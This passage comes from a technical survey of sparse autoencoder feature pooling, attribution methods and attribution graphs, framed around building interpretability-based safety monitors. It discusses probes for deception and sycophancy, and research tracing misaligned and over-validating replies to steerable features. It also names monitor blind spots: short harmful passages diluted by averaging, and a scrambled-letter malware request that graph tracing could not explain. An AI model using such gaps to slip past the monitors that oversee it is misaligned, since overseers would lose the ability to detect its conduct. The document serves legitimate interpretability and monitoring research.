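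These results may not apply to SAE features. McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe together with its pooling rule, so the weights could adapt to the rule. An SAE's features are fixed before anyone chooses how to pool their activations, which are zero on most tokens.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared last-token, mean and attention pooling and found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data. They trained their probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false claim.

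Their set-up also shows that the choice of which tokens to pool matters a lot. For high-stakes conversations, they used all the words but left out the chat template. Template tokens made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical in high- and low-stakes messages, so they diluted the signal. For sycophancy, they used only the assistant's reply. For deception, they also had to leave out the system prompt, which told the model to be honest or deceptive, because a probe could have relied on those instructions instead of detecting deception.

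Template tokens dilute SAE features in the same way. Including them in the mean makes short messages score lower than long ones with the same content, because the template takes up a larger share of a short message.

### Averaging before the SAE

Mean pooling normally encodes each token and then averages the results. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) instead averages the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn first, then trains an SAE on those averages.

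With a linear probe, it makes no difference whether we score the tokens or average their vectors first, because the average of w · h_t + b over the tokens equals w · h̄ + b, where h̄ is the average vector. The order does matter with an SAE, because its activation function σ sets weak matches to zero. Averaging first can lose an isolated signal. If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 2 and its matches on two tokens are 3 and 0, encoding first gives activations of 3 and 0, which average 1.5. Averaging first gives a match of 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation is 0. Averaging first can also raise the score of a steadier signal. If the same feature's matches on five tokens are 3, 3, 3, 1.5 and 1.5, encoding first gives an average of 1.8, because the two weaker matches become zero, while averaging first gives 2.4.

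Training on averages also changes which features the SAE learns. Information about particular words varies from token to token, so averaging largely cancels it out, while information about the reply's topic and manner persists. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes from a signal and keeps slow ones.

The experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, assistant turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and a dictionary of 32,768 features with 128 active per turn. One pass over 1.58 million turns took about 1.5 hours on four H100 GPUs. The turns contain 266 million tokens, about 170 each, so an ordinary SAE with 128 active features per token would produce more than 21,000 non-zero values for an average turn.

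They also tried two hybrids. In the nested SAE, one group of features has to reconstruct the turn's average by itself, and all the features together have to reconstruct each token. The decoupled version uses one SAE for the average and another for each token's difference from it. The table gives the reconstruction error, which is the squared error divided by the squared length of the original vector.

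| SAE | Features | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 32,768 | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 32,768 | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 16,384 for the average, 16,384 others | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Nested | 8,192 for the average, 24,576 others | 0.120 | 0.169 |
| Decoupled | 16,384 for the average, 16,384 others | 0.128 | 0.212 |

On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE does worse than replacing every vector with zeros, which would give an error of 1. On averages, the per-token SAE's error is more than three times that of the turn-averaged SAE, so feeding averages into a downloaded per-token SAE won't produce good turn-level features. The nested version comes close to the best result in both columns, which makes it a good option for anyone who needs to read both single tokens and whole turns.

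The SAE's training data also has to include both user and assistant turns. In a separate set of SAEs at four layers, those trained only on assistant turns had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on user turns. Training on both removed most of the gap.

Der and colleagues illustrate the difference between turn-averaged and per-token features with a puzzle. A user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of 88. Among the strongest turn-averaged features was one labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, not the mistake. The nested SAE also had a feature for wrong answers to such puzzles.

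This feature seems to detect errors, but it may simply detect this type of puzzle. If the models in LMSYS-Chat-1M nearly always got these puzzles wrong, a feature for the type of puzzle would have wrong answers as its top examples and would receive the same label. Running the correct answer through the SAE would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers also chose the example by hand to show the contrast.

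For a broader test, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge on 2,000 turns that the SAEs hadn't seen. In the discrimination test, the judge received the labels of a turn's features and had to pick that turn out of ten texts. In the coverage tests, it received a summary of the turn, with 24 fields for such things as topic, tone and certainty, and judged which list of features described the turn more completely. Another coverage test used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, instead of a judge to measure how similar the labels were to the summary.

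| Test | Turn-averaged | Per-token, summed | Per-token, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination: correct picks (chance is 10%) | 73.9% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| Coverage: average share of pairwise comparisons won | 87.9% | 60.2% | 67.0% |
| Coverage: average rank among five lists (1 is best) | 2.03 | 2.36 | 2.47 |
| Coverage: similarity of labels to the summary | 0.663 | 0.647 | 0.617 |

A short account of the work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports that discrimination was 74% against 95% and that the judge preferred turn-averaged features for coverage 77% of the time. The paper itself reports 79.7% for the direct comparison with maximum-pooled features.

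The two kinds of test favor different ways of combining token values. Taking the maximum ranks rare names and phrases highly, and these identify a text well. The summaries suited turn-averaged features because the prompt told Claude not to quote or paraphrase the turn, so a feature for a particular word could hardly match them.

The judge was also unreliable. When the researchers supplied the first words of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control the answer's format, Sonnet's preference for turn-averaged features over maximum-pooled ones fell to 50.6%, about chance. The same change raised the preference of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 67.8% to 84.4%. Turn-averaged features also rank first on the similarity measure, which avoids this problem, but only slightly ahead of summed ones.

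Der and colleagues write that, for ordinary features, taking the maximum gave lists that captured a turn's high-level characteristics "far less reliably than summing". They based this on reading the lists, and their own tests support it only in part. The sum did better on the ranking and the similarity measure, but the maximum won more of the pairwise comparisons.

None of these tests measured whether a feature could detect a behaviour. Der and colleagues expect turn-averaged features to do better at judging whether a whole reply shows a persona or a safety-relevant trait. This is reasonable for traits that persist through the reply, but brief harmful passages are harder to detect. Thirty tokens of dangerous instructions in a 3,000-token reply make up only 1% of the tokens being averaged, and the SAE keeps only the strongest matches, so it may drop the features for that passage.

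The researchers applied the SAE to documents about 150 times longer than the average training turn, and it still found the main topics. For a paper on rendering grass in computer graphics, it found features for computer graphics and for machine-learning research, which the summed per-token features missed. It also found "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations". The grass-rendering paper was one of two examples selected from about 50 documents, and averaging should work best for recovering a document's main topic.

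### Comparing thousands of documents

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B as a reader and pooled the token values by taking each feature's maximum. The result is an embedding, a list of 65,536 numbers that represents the document, with one number for each feature. Most features have labels, so a researcher can see what most of the numbers represent.

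Jiang and colleagues used features to find how two collections of text differ. They recorded only whether each feature was active in each document, then subtracted the share of documents where it was active in one collection from the share in the other. They had a language model summarise the largest differences and check each one against the texts. They found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than other frontier models, by 20 percentage points. The method used between an eighth and half as many language-model tokens as asking a model to find the differences directly.

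They also tested whether the embeddings could reveal rare patterns. They added ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules explained in slang, to 990 ordinary ones. They recovered the combinations by looking for features that appeared in the same documents more often than expected. A language model that read the texts found the combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

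The maximum could work for comparing collections and still describe a single turn poorly. Spurious firings that are equally common in both collections cancel out in the subtraction, but each one takes up a place in a ranked list of features for one turn. Comparing collections also requires knowing whether a document contains a property at all, and the maximum preserves the details that distinguish documents, as the discrimination test found.

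False alarms don't cancel out between two collections if one has longer documents. A feature with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token would activate falsely in about 2% of 200-token replies and 9.5% of 1,000-token replies, if tokens were independent. Comparing a model that writes short replies with one that writes long replies would then show a difference of more than seven percentage points on a concept that neither model had used. Jiang and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the proposed differences in the texts. Anyone using the raw frequencies should first match the documents by length.

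### Steadier features

Another approach keeps one reading per token but trains the features to change more slowly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) observed in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that the subject of a text usually stays the same from one word to the next, while grammar changes constantly. They therefore set aside 20% of the dictionary for high-level features and added a term to the training loss that is low when these features have similar values on neighbouring tokens and different values on tokens from other texts. Without the comparison with other texts, features could keep this term low by never changing.

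The temporal SAEs were trained on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. In a text that joined a passage of Newton's *Principia* in Latin, a genetics question and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita, the strongest temporal features changed at the boundaries between passages, while those of an ordinary Matryoshka SAE varied almost from token to token. In exam questions, the high-level features grouped tokens by subject, and the remaining features by part of speech.

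Steadier features would make the choice of pooling rule less important. If a feature reads 2 on every token of a message, its maximum, mean and last value are all 2. Steadier features also preserve where in the message a topic starts and stops, which turn averages lose. But they rely on the assumption that important properties last for several tokens. Der and colleagues chose averaging partly because conceptual features in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions.

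### Features that fire everywhere

Some features are active on almost any text. Ranking features by sum, mean or count puts these near the top for every message, although they give little information about any particular message. One example is the feature mentioned earlier that was labelled as climate change but was active on more than 96% of tokens.

The simplest way to handle features that activate very often is to drop them. When Der and colleagues looked for features linked to particular behaviours, they excluded any that were active in more than 20% of the held-out data. This is easy to apply, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and a common feature can still be informative when its activation is unusually strong.

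A builder can instead compare each score with the same feature's scores on ordinary messages of similar length:

z = (s − μ) / σ

A feature's corrected score is z = (s − μ)/σ, where s is its pooled score on the message, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of its scores on the ordinary messages. Suppose one feature scores 520, against an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so its z is 0.2. Another scores 9, against an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so its z is 4. The correction ranks the second feature above the first, even though its raw score is much lower, because its score is more unusual for that feature.

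A z-score can overstate rare features. If a feature is zero on nearly every ordinary message, its standard deviation σ is tiny, so even a weak activation gives a very large z. A percentile is safer because its meaning is clear whatever the distribution. For example, an alert set at the 99.5th percentile of ordinary replies of the same length has a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

Comparing messages with and without a behaviour can also remove common features, but only if the messages without it are well chosen. Der and colleagues had Qwen answer the same questions under opposite system prompts, such as one that encouraged flattery and one that encouraged honesty. They ranked features by the ratio of their average activations in the two sets of replies. Among the per-token features, "Harmful jailbroken AI generating dangerous or offensive content" came first for sycophancy and second for both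 hallucination and an "evil" persona. Because it ranked high for all three behaviours, it may track something they share, such as a system prompt that asks for bad conduct. A builder who wants a sycophancy score should therefore include other kinds of bad behaviour among the negative examples.

When activations were averaged over each turn, the feature with the highest ratio for hallucination was about an assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain events, even though the system prompt had told the model to invent facts confidently. The ratio is unstable when the average in the bottom half is close to zero, so the replies on which a highly ranked feature fires are worth reading.

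### From several features to one concept score

Detecting a concept often requires several features, particularly with a large dictionary. Merging them means deciding which features to include, whether to merge them before or after pooling, and how to combine their values.

Jiang and colleagues chose features by comparing their labels with a description of the property of interest, such as tone, and ignored the rest. This is quick and needs no labelled messages, but it carries over every mistake in the labels. Features can also be near-duplicates. Five of the ten top per-token features for the evil persona had "jailbreak" or "jailbroken" in their labels, so adding up all ten would count much the same evidence several times.

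When related features activate on different tokens, the score depends on whether they are merged before or after pooling over tokens. Suppose that over four tokens a "maths" feature has activations of 4, 0, 4, 0 and an "algebra" feature has 0, 4, 0, 4, because the specific feature replaces the general one on some tokens. Taking the larger value at each token gives 4, 4, 4, 4, with a mean of 4. Averaging each feature first gives 2 and 2, so the larger mean is only 2. A monitor should therefore put features that cover parts of one concept on a common scale, then merge them at each token before pooling.

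Other concepts have components that appear in different parts of a message. Instructions for making a poison might include the name of a substance in one sentence and a procedure several sentences later. In this case it makes more sense to pool each feature over the message and then take the smaller of the two scores, which is high only if both components are present. Taking the smaller value at each token would give zero throughout, since the two features never fire on the same token.

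A weighted sum lets partial evidence add up, and a builder with labelled examples can learn the weights or a set of rules. Goodfire's launch announcement for Ember describes a decision tree that classifies the sentiment of financial text using three features: "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". It was right 75% of the time, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how common each sentiment was. Because the tree is easy to inspect, a reader can see that it would have trouble with other kinds of good news.

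If any one of several features can raise an alert, their false positives accumulate. Ten features that each flag 0.5% of harmless messages would together flag 4.9% if they fired independently. The builder should therefore set the threshold on the merged score, using ordinary messages of realistic length, even if every feature already has its own threshold.

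## Finding which features influenced the reply

A high concept score shows that a concept is present in a message, but not that it affected the reply. To find what did, an analyst chooses a target, a number that represents the part of the reply to be explained, and estimates how much each feature raised or lowered it. The methods range from one multiplication per feature to a map of the model's computation on one prompt. Different methods can give different results, and the choice of target affects the result as much as the choice of method.

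### Choosing a target

The simplest target is the logit of one token, the raw score the model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Another is the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens, such as "Yes" and "No". A third is the log-probability of the whole reply, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

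Suppose a model is about to answer "Is this email a scam?" with "Yes, probably." It gives "Yes" a logit of 5 and "No" a logit of 3, and all other tokens together count as much as one token with a logit of 2. Removing a "yes-or-no question" feature would lower both logits by 3. Removing an "online scams" feature would lower the logit of "Yes" by 1.2 and raise that of "No" by 0.8. Removing an "uncertainty" feature would affect only the later word "probably", lowering its log-probability by 1.5. The table shows how much each feature contributes to each target.

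| Feature | Logit of "Yes" | "Yes" minus "No" | Log-probability of "Yes, probably." |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes-or-no question | 3.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| online scams | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| uncertainty | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

A different feature ranks first for each target. The question feature raises "Yes" and "No" equally, so it explains why the model gave a yes-or-no answer but not why that answer was "Yes".

The same thing happens in real models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied how an 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features for sport in general raised the logits of basketball, football and other sports. Features linked to Michael Jordan led to basketball features, which raised "basketball" and lowered "football". Both groups matter if the target is the logit of "basketball", but much of the general sport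 features' effect should cancel if the target is the logit of "basketball" minus that of "football".

A logit difference works well when there is a clear alternative, such as refusing instead of complying, and the two replies start with different tokens. A behaviour spread over many tokens requires the log-probability of the whole reply. But most tokens in a long reply follow from grammar and topic, so features for grammar and topic can make the features behind the behaviour hard to find. Subtracting the result for a second reply to the same prompt removes much of the contribution from grammar and topic.

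The target also determines which tokens to examine. The model computes the logit of "Yes" at the token before it, which in a chat is usually the last token of the template text that opens the assistant's turn. Features that activate on "Yes" itself come too late to have caused that word and can only influence the rest of the reply.

### Four ways to estimate influence

In the table, y is the target, f_i is the activation of feature i, v_i is its decoder direction, and u is the vector that the model compares with its final residual stream to compute a token's logit. A forward pass runs the model once. A backward pass then computes gradients, the rates at which y changes with each number inside the model.

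| Method | Estimate for feature i | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | f_i (v_i · u) | One dot product per feature |
| Gradient times activation | f_i × ∂y/∂f_i | One forward and one backward pass for all features |
| Integrated gradients | f_i × the average of ∂y/∂f_i as the feature rises from 0 to f_i | Several backward passes, often ten or more |
| Ablation | y with the feature − y without it | One extra forward pass per feature |

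**Direct contribution** works because a feature adds f_i v_i to the residual stream, and the logit is the dot product of that stream with u. If f_i is 4 and v_i · u is 0.3, the feature adds 1.2 to the logit. This calculation treats the model's final rescaling step as fixed. The method ignores what later layers do with the feature. It also gives zero to any feature on an earlier token, because that feature can reach the prediction only through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. An "online scams" feature on the word "scam" would therefore score zero for the answer "Yes".

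Ameisen and colleagues ranked features in several ways on 20 prompts and compared the rankings with the effect of ablating each feature. A feature's direct effect on the logit, which in their version includes what attention carries from earlier tokens, predicted the effect of ablation better than its activation did. A score that also included indirect paths through other features predicted it best.

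**Gradient times activation** includes those indirect paths. For a feature in the residual stream, ∂y/∂f_i is the dot product of v_i with the gradient of y at that token, so one backward pass is enough to compute it for every feature on every token. The example below has three features.

| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
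| C | 5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

Feature B affected the target most, though it was the least active, and A, the most active, affected it least. C has a negative attribution because it lowered the target.

The method assumes that the gradient stays about the same as the feature falls to zero. Suppose the output is min(f, 1), where f is the feature's activation, so the output rises with f until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At f = 3, a small change in f doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times activation gives 3 × 0 = 0. Ablation gives min(3, 1) − min(0, 1) = 1, because the feature is responsible for the whole output.

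**Integrated gradients** fixes this by averaging the gradient along the path from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1. In practice, the analyst samples a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points (0.3, 0.6, 0.9, ..., 3), three have a gradient of 1, so the estimated attribution is 0.9.

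Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared integrated gradients, using ten backward passes, with RelP, which needs only one. RelP runs the model normally but simplifies the backward pass by treating nonlinear steps as multiplication by a fixed number. In the example, RelP would treat min(3, 1) as 3 multiplied by 1/3, giving the right answer of 1. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost all their tests. However, it did not improve the results for SAEs trained on the residual stream, which include most of the downloadable SAEs described earlier.

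**Ablation** measures the change instead of estimating it, but it is slow. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) typically use an SAE with 2 million features at OpenAI. They say a separate forward pass for each feature would take too much compute. A practical compromise is to rank all features by gradient times activation, then ablate the top 50 or 100.

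To ablate a feature, the analyst subtracts f_i v_i from h and runs the rest of the model. Replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction minus the feature would also remove the reconstruction error, which could itself change the output.

The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the feature's activation. Setting a feature to zero can produce activations that the model never encounters on ordinary text, so many researchers set it to its average instead. In the min(f, 1) example, if f averages 1.5 on ordinary text, ablating to the average gives an effect of 0 instead of 1. Both results are correct, but ablating to zero tests whether the output depends on the feature being active at all, while ablating to the average tests whether it depends on the feature being higher than usual.

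Ablation can also miss a feature when another feature can produce the same effect. Suppose the output is min(f + g, 1) and both features are 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so ablation gives each a score of zero, although removing both lowers the output to 0. Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5 if both rise from zero together. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, ran into what may be the same problem with attention heads, the separate units in each attention layer. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads to change one answer, but fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads from changing in response. Ablating groups of related features as well as single ones helps catch such cases.

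### Tracing a feature back to the user's words

An analyst can also treat a feature as the target and find which input tokens activated it. In the table at the start, the "online scams" feature had an activation of 2.5 on the reply's first word, "Yes". If the user's word "scam" caused that activation, a monitor that reads the reply's features is partly measuring the user's question.

The target here is the feature's pre-activation, its value before the SAE removes weak matches. This is the encoder row w_i times h, plus an offset. Each input token s starts as a vector e_s, its embedding, and its contribution is approximately

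e_s · ∂(w_i · h)/∂e_s

One backward pass gives this for every input token. The pre-activation is a better target than the activation because the activation has zero gradient whenever the feature is off. But the method has the same weakness as gradient times activation, and deep models have many steps at which the gradient can shrink to near zero.

Changing the text gives a more direct check. The analyst replaces "scam" with "receipt", keeps the reply fixed, and measures how much the feature's activation on "Yes" falls. This takes one forward pass per replacement. A replacement that fits the sentence is better than a deletion, which changes the grammar and shifts the position of every later token.

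### Comparing good and bad replies from one model

OpenAI previously looked for the causes of misaligned behaviour by comparing a model before and after harmful training. Researchers selected the features whose activations changed most, then raised or lowered each one, a technique called steering, to see whether the behaviour changed. This method requires two closely related models, and the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour.

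Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead used one model that sometimes behaves badly. They gave it the same prompt several times and collected pairs of replies, one with the behaviour and one without. For each reply, they estimated how much each feature on the prompt's tokens had raised the reply's probability:

δ_i,t = −(g_t · v_i) × ((h_t − h̄) · v_i)

Here g_t is the gradient of the reply's negative log-probability at token t, and h̄ is the average activation over many prompts. The second factor measures how far the activation lies above average along the feature's direction. Because of the minus sign, δ is positive when the feature makes the reply more likely. They averaged δ over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the good reply's average from the bad reply's, and averaged the differences over all the pairs.

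Suppose the activation is 2 above average along a feature's direction, and the gradient along that direction is −0.5 for the bad reply and 0.1 for the good one. The δ values are then 1.0 and −0.2, and their difference is 1.2.

The prompt's activations are the same for both replies, because the model computes them before it writes either one. Ranking the prompt's features by the difference in their activations would therefore give zero for every feature. Attribution can show which features favoured the bad reply because it uses gradients, which differ between the two replies.

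The first test used a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and become misaligned more broadly. From 35 pairs of replies, the researchers took the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. They lowered each feature in the misaligned model and raised it in a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 then graded the new replies. The second test used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

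In both tests, more of these 100 features could steer the behaviour than of the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned and well-behaved models, and their average effect was larger. The tests don't show how much of this improvement comes from attribution, because the two lists also came from different comparisons. The first compared pairs of replies by one model, while the second compared two models.

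Raising the same feature produced the largest increase in both tests, 53% for misalignment and 40% for undesirable validation. GPT-5 had described this feature as long-form political argument, based on its strongest examples in ordinary text. But raising it produced provocative and aggressive replies, and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. An analyst who searched the labels for "misalignment" or "flattery" would probably have missed it.

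Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the feature produced the original replies, especially when the researchers raised it in a different model. Lowering the feature in the misaligned model tests this more directly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also advise using replies the model wrote itself, because attribution on someone else's text would explain a reply the model might never have given.

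### Building an attribution graph

The methods so far give each feature a score but don't show how features affect one another. An attribution graph shows this for one prompt. Its nodes are input tokens, features and possible next tokens, and its edges show how much each node raised or lowered a later one.

The first step is to build a replacement model. Each layer of a language model contains an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the block of neurons that processes each token separately. An SAE describes a vector, but not how an MLP changes it. A transcoder is a similar network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. This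 shortens the graph, because one feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. When it replaced all the model's MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest predictions.

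A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the second step corrects it for that prompt. At every token and layer, the researchers add back the part of the MLP's output that the features don't reproduce, and each correction becomes an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns (which set how much each token takes from earlier tokens) and the divisors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original.

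Freezing also makes the effect of one feature on the next linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A_s→t = f_s × w_s→t

where w_s→t is the total strength of all the paths from s to t that don't pass through another feature. A feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, a basketball feature might receive 3.0 from Michael Jordan features, 0.6 from an input token, −0.4 from a feature for another sport and 1.0 from error nodes, for a total of 4.2. Computing the edges takes a backward pass for each target, so the cost rises with the number of active features.

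Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the third step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering the same node. In the example the total is 5.0, so the Michael Jordan features supply 0.6 of the basketball feature's input. If the basketball feature supplies 0.5 of the input to the logit, the Michael Jordan features have an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 through that path. If they also supply 0.1 directly, their total influence is 0.4. With these shares in a matrix A, the sum over paths of every length is

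B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98% of the influence left in the graph. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. For one prompt about an acronym, the pruned graph had 55 nodes.

Two scores measure how much of the computation the features explain. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. In the basketball example, error nodes supply 1.0 of the node's total input of 5.0, so its share is 0.8. The stricter replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through features. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.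 Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Their paths are longer, which gives an error more chances to interrupt them.

### Testing a graph on the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, which can produce the right output by a different route than the original model. The last step is to change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. For "36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed and the tens digit stayed the same, as expected from the graph.

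Some of this agreement is almost automatic. With attention frozen, changing a feature nearly always has the predicted effect on the next feature, because the edge measures that same linear effect. Effects further along the path are a better test. The researchers also grouped features, often pushed them well below zero, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. These choices make a graph easier to confirm.

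Broader tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement and original models, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). The effects diverged more in later layers, so a graph is more reliable for short paths than for long ones.

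A graph may not explain some kinds of behaviour at all. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. A safety monitor will probably have to process this kind of text.

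Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model makes up an answer, an analyst has to find out why the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name such as Michael Jordan and one with an unknown name such as "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair.

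Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire and other organisations, describe replications on small open models. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B activated features for Texas and then for saying "Austin", and also used a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. The researchers stress that a graph shows only what happened on one prompt. A graph of a model adding 57 and 39, for example, doesn't show the model's general method for adding two numbers.

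Neuronpedia lets anyone make graphs for some open models without training a transcoder. Training one for a new model is much more work. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 2B and about 3,840 hours for a larger one on Gemma 2 9B.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Because attention is frozen, a graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year in which World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but it did not show the important step, which was how the model picked that option over the others.

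Kamath and colleagues addressed this by splitting attention into pairs of features. An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score, and a higher score makes the later token, called the query, take more information from the earlier one, called the key. The score is

score = h_query · (W h_key)

where W is a matrix that belongs to the head. Writing both vectors as sums of SAE features turns the score into a sum of terms, one for each pair:

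f_i f_j × (v_i · W v_j)

If a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3, and their match under W is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The score also includes terms for the SAE's constant offset and its reconstruction error.

The researchers also needed to know which attention heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. The researchers therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. With this method, however, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for inputs very close to the original prompt.

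On the World War II question, the heads that carried the answer responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. Suppressing these features on B and adding them to A or C supported this explanation. The researchers could not fully trace how these features arose, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

The researchers also used their method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks a statement. When asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, the model says "Yes". Some attention heads responded when the color and the fruit matched, and others when they did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the color first and then compare, but they found no clear evidence of that.

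A token's attention score doesn't fully explain how much attention it gets. A head divides its attention among all the available tokens, so one token can get the most because the others scored low. The pairs of features that lowered the other scores are available, but an analyst has to look for them by hand.

### Graphs of whole conversations

A graph with a node for every active feature on every token soon becomes too large for a chat. Der and colleagues built smaller graphs from their turn-averaged SAEs, which describe each message with a single set of features. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, with 128 active features at each of four layers, their graph has about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000.

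The edge from feature A in one turn to feature B in another is

W_A→B = (1/|T_A|) Σ_t f_A,t × (v_A · g_t)

where |T_A| is the number of tokens in A's turn and g_t is the gradient of B's average pre-activation at token t. This is gradient times activation, averaged over the turn. For a turn-averaged feature, f_A,t is the same on every token. The formula also works for ordinary features, so Der and colleagues could compare the two.

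One test of whether the graphs could identify the relevant part of a long prompt used a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. The target paragraph's share of the attribution was always higher than its share for a neutral request, but by only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For a multiplication question, the share of the paragraph on maths rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. An equal split among 12 paragraphs would give each 8.3%, and four of the eight target paragraphs remained below that. The raw shares alone would therefore be a poor guide to which instruction mattered, so the comparison with a neutral request is essential. Ordinary per-token features did about as well.

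The second test was a 14-turn conversation in which the model refused, complied, and then produced repetitive nonsense. The researchers pruned the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300 and picked out a path by hand. The path led from features for safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns, through one for jailbreak prompts, to one for repetitive text. With per-token features, the path from the repetition led back to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The turn-level account is easier to believe, but it comes from one conversation, and the researchers made many choices in building it.

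The researchers also tested the edges on 300 conversations with two, four or six turns. They made 36,000 interventions, covering the 40 strongest edges in each graph for three types of SAE. In each intervention, they pushed the residual stream a fixed distance along the source feature's direction on every token of that feature's turn, then measured the change in the target feature. The change had the predicted sign in at least 95% of cases in every graph. Edge weights also correlated with the size of the change, though less strongly in longer conversations and for turn-averaged features than in shorter conversations and for per-token features.

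This is stronger evidence for the gradients than for any explanation of a reply. Slightly changing a feature's activation tests whether the gradient is right near the current value, but it wouldn't reveal the problem in the min(f, 1) example, where the gradient is right but the attribution is wrong. The test also measured the effect on other features, not on the words the model wrote. To test an explanation of a reply, an analyst would have to remove the source feature and measure how much the reply's log-probability changes.

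The nested SAE, which has features for both turns and tokens, looks like the best choice for turn-level graphs. It had the highest completeness and replacement scores, followed by the per-token SAE and then the turn-averaged SAE.

### Tracing circuits without an SAE

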